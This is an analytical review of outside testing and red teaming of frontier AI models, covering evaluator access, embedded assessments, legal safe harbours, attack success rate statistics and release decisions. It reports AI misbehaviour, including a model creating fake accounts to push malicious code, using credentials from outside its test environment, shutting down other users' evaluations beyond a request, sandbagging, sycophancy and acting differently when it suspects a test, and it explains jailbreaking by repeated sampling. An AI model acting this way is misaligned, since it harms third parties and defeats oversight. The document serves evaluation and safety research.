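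Internal access also helps testers explain a refusal or a poor score. A model that fails a virology test may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. Testing a helpful-only version can often settle which, without access to the internals, but this is less useful if the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. To detect sandbagging, testers can train a simple program to recognise patterns associated with it in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a question. They can also alter the activations and see whether a missing ability appears.

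Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a trigger such as an odd phrase, are perhaps the clearest example of why access matters. A tester who can only ask the model questions would have to guess the trigger. Charnock and colleagues think some backdoors are very hard to find this way, even if the tester has the whole training dataset, but easier to find with white-box access.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models whose parameters anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box testing on a closed commercial model. If a tester brings out a dangerous ability by changing a model's activations, an ordinary customer may have no way to do the same. The finding matters more if someone could steal the model or if customers can train it further.

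### What testers have received

Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, though elsewhere in the paper they give the time as one week. They argue that testers with so little time can mostly run tools they already have and find obvious weaknesses, and can seldom design a new test or repeat one that failed.

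Other developers gave testers longer. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest any outside tester had before release was two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI fell short of the Code's example of 20 business days, or four weeks. The xAI figure comes from the company, which did not name its testers, so nobody outside can ask them about it. Despite the extra time, Google's testers had only black-box access, though they could switch off the safety filters.

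Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessment of frontier AI as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than the public. The few who saw a model early rarely had more than a few weeks to test it. Limits on the number of questions slowed them down, some software faults appeared only after hours of testing, and developers sometimes updated a model partway through, which made the earlier results useless. Some companies would not promise to keep the test questions out of their training data.

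The review also found that most assessments examined a model at a single point in time and seldom looked at the company behind it. Many of the review's contributors work for organisations that carry out assessments and would gain from greater demand for them. The review relies partly on their own experience, though there may be no better source because so many contracts are confidential.

Brundage and colleagues want this kind of testing to grow into auditing, in which experts verify a company's safety claims using confidential information. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The highest, which they say is not yet feasible, would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had "audited anything", but Brundage and colleagues count its 2025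 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at their lowest level.

Access improved for some evaluators in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, apart from what the report noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR and SecureBio also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. These are well-known evaluators working with leading developers, so their access may not be a good guide to what a newer or more critical group would be offered.

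### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model from outside the company misses some of the risk. Developers now use their own models to write code and run experiments, and the harm such a model could do depends partly on its permissions and on how well the company monitors it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work in the developer's offices with roughly the same access as an employee who does similar safety work. They would interview staff, read incident reports and attack the company's internal safety systems.

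METR carried out the first assessment of this kind at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks red teaming some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed one problem in less than a day. METR judged that at least one flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing the company's infrastructure.

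The second, at OpenAI in July and August, examined the Hugging Face hack. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. The AI agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

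The Anthropic case is good evidence that an outsider with inside access can find flaws that a capable company has missed. But it is one person's work on part of one company's systems, and the OpenAI visit came after the damage. Neither case can show how often a permanent team would prevent an incident.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, because a company's internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. Continuous presence would also let evaluators follow a model through training. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which its outputs mentioned a possible evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. Some warning signs of this kind may disappear before the model is finished, so a test of the final version would miss them.

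Under the proposal, the evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details but not criticism, and would have to say publicly which recommendations it accepted. A senior employee would be responsible for the response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. The evaluators would have no power to stop a release. They might also grow too friendly with the people they see every day, so the paper suggests that colleagues who do not work at the company review their findings from time to time.

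The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement, with desks and company laptops for the evaluators.

### Developers' objections

Security is the most serious objection to deeper access. Each additional account gives thieves another way into the system, and an evaluator who has removed a model's refusals has a tool that could help with a cyberattack. Researchers have also worked out details of a model's design from its word probabilities. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, expects rising security requirements to make outside access harder.

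Developers can reduce the danger by letting evaluators run deeper tests through a controlled interface, which keeps the model's parameters on the company's servers. For the most sensitive work, on-site testing may be safer than remote access because evaluators can use the company's computers in a supervised room. Security is therefore a much stronger reason to refuse evaluators a copy of the model than to stop them from examining it on the company's systems.

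Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator cannot forget what a company's engineers have explained. According to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), METR's precautions include sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a code name. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, such as the year that some American bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. They add that a developer's own employees may be free to move to a competitor at once.

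This is a good answer to the worry about evaluators changing jobs, but it does not deal with an organisation that assesses competing developers in the same year, as METR did. The developers could ask for separate teams, but few people are qualified to staff them.

Outside testing also takes staff time. Engineers have to set up accounts, explain systems and fix faults, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A four-week test could delay the release, or the model could change so much during the test that the results no longer apply. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save some effort. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the costs, and note that OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" after the Hugging Face incident. Their comparison is a judgment, because they do not estimate what a permanent team would cost.

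Developers may also fear what evaluators will find. A court could order an evaluator to hand over its notes, as one ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. One possible concession is an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. More companies might then take part, but the public would be least likely to see the most important reports. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid the risk by declining to take part, which is an argument for making them compulsory.

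### Legal risks for uninvited testers

Researchers who test a public model without an invitation can break the developer's terms of service, because red teamers have to try to get around safeguards and ask for harmful material, and the terms commonly forbid both. The developer can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

An invitation does not always solve this, because it can spoil the test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a company would notice someone splitting a cyberattack into innocent-looking requests sent from several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment undermines tests of this kind. The researcher needs ordinary accounts, and therefore protection from the rules that apply to those accounts.

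Laws against hacking add a further risk. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, ruling that people do not break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. A researcher who only types prompts into a chatbot is therefore unlikely to face prosecution. But the policy does not prevent a company from suing, and it may not cover a test for racial bias because it concerns security flaws. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also bans unauthorised access, and Parliament passed it without a general defence for researchers.

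The law is strictest on sexual images of children. In Britain, making a realistic image of this kind is a crime even if it is computer-generated, and wanting to test a model is no defence. American federal law also makes producing or possessing such material a serious crime, with no general exception for red teaming. Testers therefore cannot legally check an image generator by the usual method of trying to make it produce the forbidden output. Developers can search their training data for known abuse images, or check whether a filter blocks a request before the model generates an image. Neither method shows for certain what the model would produce if the filter failed.

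In November 2025 the British government proposed to change this by amending its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce these images. Authorisation suits this testing better than a general exemption, which offenders could try to use as an excuse. The amendment would not protect an independent researcher who tested models without permission.

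### Safe harbours and reporting flaws

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. In return, researchers would have to follow rules such as reporting flaws responsibly. Because criminals could also claim to be researchers, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants. It also suggests that people who lose their accounts should be able to appeal.

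A company can give permission to test its own systems, which removes much of the risk under hacking laws. But the company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or make it legal to create an image of child abuse. A safe harbour from developers therefore covers most red teaming of chatbots, but legislators have to deal with the hardest cases.

Protection for researchers also affects whether flaws get fixed. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which presents later work by Longpre and colleagues, warns that many researchers report flaws to only one developer or to none. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so developers who aren't told remain exposed. The group drew up a checklist for researchers and asked developers to protect those who follow good practice. It also proposed a central body that would pass each report to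 every developer whose model might have the flaw. Software companies have had similar arrangements for decades, but a jailbreak may be harder to fix than a software bug, and sharing reports with more developers makes a leak more likely.

Developers that signed the EU's Code have since promised not to retaliate against the independent evaluators it covers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours as work to be done. They would limit the protection to testers who follow established good practice, and warn against leaving victims of a harmful test with nobody to hold liable. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend writing similar protection into embedded evaluators' contracts. These measures mostly help people a developer has already accepted, so an outsider testing through an ordinary account still depends on the company tolerating it.

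## What a red-team result shows and does not show

Even testers with good access and legal protection have to report their findings in a form that others can use. They often report an attack success rate, such as 5%. Red teams calculate this rate in different ways, and the safer of two models can have the higher rate, so it should not be read as a safety score.

### What the rate counts

A red team usually starts with a list of goals, such as getting the model to explain how to build a phishing website. It may try each goal once or hundreds of times. The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The success rate per goal is the share of goals the team achieves at least once, so it tends to rise as the team makes more attempts at each goal.

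Srivastava and colleagues define the attack success rate per attempt, as the share of all inputs that produce a forbidden reply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out that the rates in jailbreak studies instead reflect the share of goals met. They found that papers often don't make clear how they calculated the rate.

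If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the result of one attempt does not affect the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Two failure rates can't be compared directly when they are based on different numbers of attempts. One developer reports that System A fails on 5% of single attempts. Another reports that System B fails on 20% of goals when each goal gets ten attempts. If attempts are independent and equally likely to fail, B fails on only about 2.2% of single attempts (1 − 0.8^(1/10)), and A would fail on about 40% of goals over ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10).

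| | One attempt per goal | Ten attempts per goal |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 5% (reported) | about 40% |
| System B | about 2.2% | 20% (reported) |

B is the safer system on both measures if every goal is equally hard to achieve, but real goals differ in difficulty. If attackers always achieved a fifth of the goals against B and never achieved the rest, their success rate would be 20% after one attempt or ten, and A would be safer on a single attempt. The reported 20% is consistent with any single-attempt rate from 2.2% to 20%. Readers can determine the actual rate only if the developer publishes the results of individual attempts at each goal.

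### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it validly. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition. In red teaming, the quantity depends on what counts as success, which goals attackers are likely to have, and what resources they can use, including the number of attempts.

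Published research has broken the first condition. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established method. The established method refined its prompt over 500 rounds and then got one reply per request. Their jailbreak collected 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a program picked the most promising. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so we cannot tell from the two figures which method is better.

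Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 replies to each request at every setting. Success on a single try stayed near 20% at almost all settings. Success within 49 tries rose with the "temperature", a setting that controls how varied a model's replies are. More variety lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked, and that chance adds up over 49 tries.

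They then sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the gap between the figures is uncertain, but the results suggest that an attacker can often succeed by repeating a plain request.

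Those 160 requests also illustrate the second condition, because many of them were not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote them to break AI companies' usage policies, yet one asked for tips on adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be acceptable for two. The reported success rate of more than 80% on these requests is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 was unsafe.

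The argument is about rates, so it does not affect the older use of red teaming, which is to find examples. A single transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon proves that the model can do so, however rarely it does.

### Finding nothing

An exercise that finds no failures can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose testers draw 300 requests at random from those the system normally receives, and it handles all of them properly. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials, so it would take about 30,000 clean trials to show a failure rate below one in 10,000.

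A conclusion from a random sample of requests applies only to requests sampled in the same way. An attacker instead reads each refusal and rewrites the request to find a weak spot. A system might pass almost every random test and still fail every time on one odd phrasing that the sample never included. An attacker who can't find such a phrasing can keep trying. If a system fails on 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

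Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Readers cannot convert this statement into a failure rate, because a search for jailbreaks is not a random sample. How strong the evidence is depends on who searched, for how long and with what access. A month of failed attempts would be strong evidence of improvement if the team had broken each of the last three models within a day, but weak evidence if the team had no record of finding jailbreaks.

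### Measuring the attacker's effort

Some testers report how much work an attack took. UK AISI timed its own experts as they looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The British government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although every system could still be bypassed in some way. The announcement is based on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of work on more than 30 systems.

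This measure can distinguish between two systems that a persistent expert would always break eventually, even though the success rate might be 100% for both. It is also closer to what a defender wants to know, which is how much an attack would cost.

But the number of hours depends heavily on the expert. Few people can do this work, so one lucky guess can change the result, and a team that has practised on earlier models reuses its methods on the next one. If the team stops after 40 hours without success, 40 hours is only a minimum for the time needed. Discovering a jailbreak can also take much longer than using it, since the next attacker may need only a few minutes to copy a working method that someone has posted online. An attacker might also have an AI system do the searching, and expert hours would then be a poor guide to the resources needed.

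### Skill, graders and versions

Every result depends on the testers' skill, because weak attackers can make poor safeguards look strong. A regulator could check a red team's skill by giving it a model with a known flaw and seeing whether the team finds the flaw. Tests of a model's abilities can also mislead when the tasks are too easy. METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

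Graders can distort a result even if the attackers are good. They miss some real failures and flag some harmless replies, and the balance between these errors may differ from one system to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on exactly half of all attempts, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured failure rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. The first rate would result if the grader caught 76% of the real failures and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies, making 38 + 8 flags per 100 attempts. The second would result if it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30%, making 45 + 15.

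Changing the grader can reverse which of two models appears easier to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a grader that followed fixed rules. When ChatGPT graded the attacks, the rate was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Testers can correct for these errors by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions on each system. The true rate is the reported rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the second system above, that gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.50. The correction matters more as failures become rare. If a system fails on 1% of attempts, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, the reported rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported failures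 will be false alarms. But people define hate speech and some other harms differently, so for these there is no agreed answer to check the grader against.

A result can also be accurate for a version of a model that the public never uses. METR (2026) based its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and dated them 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

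Products built on the same model can have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A jailbreak test on Fable therefore shows little about how easily an approved customer could misuse Mythos. Fable's safeguards also change between versions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Test results from the old safeguards cannot confirm this, so testers would have to attack the new ones.

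### Models that suspect a test

Even a test of the exact product on sale may mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. UK AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 would act against its developer's or users' intentions. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Pogorelec reported that Anthropic had acknowledged in November that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being in a test than the company's other recent models did, which makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

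This makes good results hard to interpret. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop might reflect better training or a greater ability to recognise a trap. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic have disagreed over the same two explanations for why other newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

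A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this in its own audits by examining the model's internal computations, and had an AI judge score each transcript. The judge linked a specific choice by the model to its awareness of being tested in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The 43% is not comparable with UK AISI's 96%, which comes from a different set of tests and counts cases where the model only considered that it might be being tested.

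This is a good objection, because a regulator needs to know the size of the effect to correct for it. Testers could estimate it by running more and less realistic versions of the same scenario, or by suppressing the model's internal signals of suspicion and checking whether it behaves worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

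An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 suggests that a model does not always behave better when it suspects it is being tested. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

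Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model has picked up signs of a test, because it may behave badly when it detects no monitoring. This problem is smaller for tests of a separate filter that blocks requests about topics such as nerve agents, because a simple filter responds to the text of a request and does not infer why somebody sent it.

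### From a harmful answer to real harm

A leaked credit card number does harm as soon as the wrong person reads it. Advice on making a virus is different, because somebody still has to follow it. An uplift study can measure how much the advice would help them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

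Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Similar models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but the models used in the laboratory frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices may not know enough to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

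The trial does not rule out that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

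The researchers also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were novices, the models date from mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

Newer models may help skilled people more. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 with teams that included experts. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report in the exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A red team that graded only how expert the text looked could easily have overestimated the danger.

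### What a regulator can conclude

Suppose the EU's AI Office receives a report on a new model. An outside team made 500 attempts to get help with cyberattacks, and ten succeeded. If the transcripts support the team's judgment, they prove that the safeguards can fail, and the Office can ask what the developer has done about each case. If the attempts were also independent and representative of a defined kind of attack, the Office can estimate that the safeguards fail against it roughly 1% to 4% of the time.

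The Office can't conclude that the model is safer than a competitor's with a reported rate of 5%. Both teams would need comparable attackers and the same goals, number of tries and definition of success. The Office would also need to know how often the grader was wrong on each model. Comparing the model with the developer's previous one is more practical, because one team can attack both under the same conditions. The team should include new attacks, in case the developer has trained the new model to resist the old ones.

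The ten successes also do not show whether a criminal could have carried out an attack with the model's help. To judge that, the Office would need a trial with people of the relevant skill, or other evidence that the advice works. The 490 failed attempts do not show that the safeguards would stop an expert who had a month to try. A separate search by skilled attackers would be better evidence, if the report stated who they were, how long they searched and whether they attacked the version on sale.

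Much of this depends on details that a headline rate leaves out. The Office has the power to demand the record of each attempt, and its staff could then regrade the replies and recalculate the rate for one attempt or ten.

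## From a finding to a release decision

A red team can report a flaw, but other people in the company usually decide how serious it is, who will fix it and whether to release the model. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied stopped a release. More recently, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra that September over safety concerns (Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*).

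### How a company handles a finding

Outsiders can follow one finding, about Anthropic's Fable 5, through most of the process. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit (a working method of attack). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that this finding prompted the export controls of June 2026, one of the government's interventions that month.

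The company first needs a record of the finding. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic before anyone else, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with US officials. Anthropic now takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. A written report leaves a dated record, which makes it harder for a manager to drop unnoticed than a remark made in a meeting.

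Someone then rates the finding's severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack would need, and how easily an attacker could find the technique. The total score sets a minimum severity level. Assessors can assign a higher level, for example if no quick fix exists, but not a lower one.

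This rule prevents a manager from getting a rating lowered once it has been set. But the assessors still choose the four scores, and a zero for the first one ends the process. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

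Anthropic had made a similar argument about Amazon's finding. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic officials told the government that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. The government had overridden the company's rating. Anthropic's new scale would probably have favoured the company's side of the dispute, which is a good reason for others to help write it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to develop common scoring with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

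The repair usually goes to the engineers responsible for the faulty part, who also have a launch date to meet. If they want to postpone the fix, a manager senior to both the engineers and the testers has to decide, and the only record may be an entry in a list of open problems.

The engineers can retrain the model, add a filter or restrict who may use it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5, and that this filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for selected American organisations. If a filter annoys paying customers, product managers may ask for a weaker one.

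A retest should repeat the original attack, try variations of it and measure how much legitimate work the fix now blocks.

Finally, someone senior decides whether to accept the remaining risk. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings on catastrophic risks and collect comments from colleagues. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety framework, then makes the final decision. Anthropic publishes the conclusion and some of the evidence in the system card.

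### Pressure on the testers

These steps can all exist on paper while managers discourage testers from finding anything serious. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, and coded the interviews for recurring themes. The participants, recruited through social networks and referrals, included employees of technology companies, contractors, university researchers and an outside expert in risk management. More than half had less than a year's experience.

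Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after the software was built. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise the boss hinted that the defenders should win, because this would avoid trouble later. Another tested weather forecasting software and found a way to pause its sensors. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and considered using them in promotions. They later ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders could not fix the flaw.

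Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model also tended to search more narrowly, looking for the faults those colleagues expected. One manager assumed that the engineers would have dealt with any attacks already documented online and told testers to avoid them, so the testing could not show whether those attacks still worked.

Some red teaming had become a formality. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, since regulators would probably pursue the least compliant company. Testers were also in a weak position to object. In one project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team was four part-time interns.

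Ren and colleagues provide good evidence that these pressures exist, but not of how common they are. The sample is small, entirely Chinese and mostly gives the testers' side. Ren and colleagues did not count how many findings went unfixed, and their study cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the same problems. But late testing and launch deadlines also occur outside China. Like Majumdar and colleagues, Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when a design is easier to change, but they did not test whether this would help.

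### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had started rewarding the model in training for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

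The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update.

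By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call".

The testers had given a useful but vague warning. It came from informal spot checks, not red teaming, which OpenAI reserved for frontier models and risky new products. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that harmed well-meaning ones. The user trial was also a poor reason to overrule the testers, because it measured whether people liked the new version, and people often like flattery. A similar signal had helped cause the problem in training.

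OpenAI said it would block launches over faults in a model's behaviour, including deception and personality problems, even if the evidence was qualitative and the numbers looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. These changes give testers' impressions more weight, but OpenAI did not set a number of objections that would stop a launch.

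### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

A year later Anthropic made the opposite decision about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's standard hacking tests had become too easy. The model solved all 35 challenges in one benchmark on all ten attempts, so testers gave it real software. Anthropic says that within a few weeks the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

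Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws than its ability to find them, which also helps defenders. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did this reliably in a test of 250 trials, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine such steps into complete attacks.

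Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners, to find and fix flaws in important software. Testing contributed much more directly to this decision than to OpenAI's, but the decisive results showed what the model could do, not that a red team had broken its safeguards. Anthropic states that its safety framework did not require the restriction, and its assessment under that framework had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Executives therefore used their own judgment to go beyond the framework.

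An earlier decision about the same model went less well. Before letting staff use it widely on internal systems, Anthropic held a 24-hour review with about a dozen kinds of test. Research leaders read the recommendation and approved internal use, which began on 24 February. The review missed the most worrying behaviour. For example, when a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation, the model shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic explains that the worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long sessions, which the review had not tested enough. It adjusted the model's training and added new tests, and it plans to repeat the review for future models.

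Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. According to Epoch AI, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but one release without a catastrophe does not show that the risk was small.

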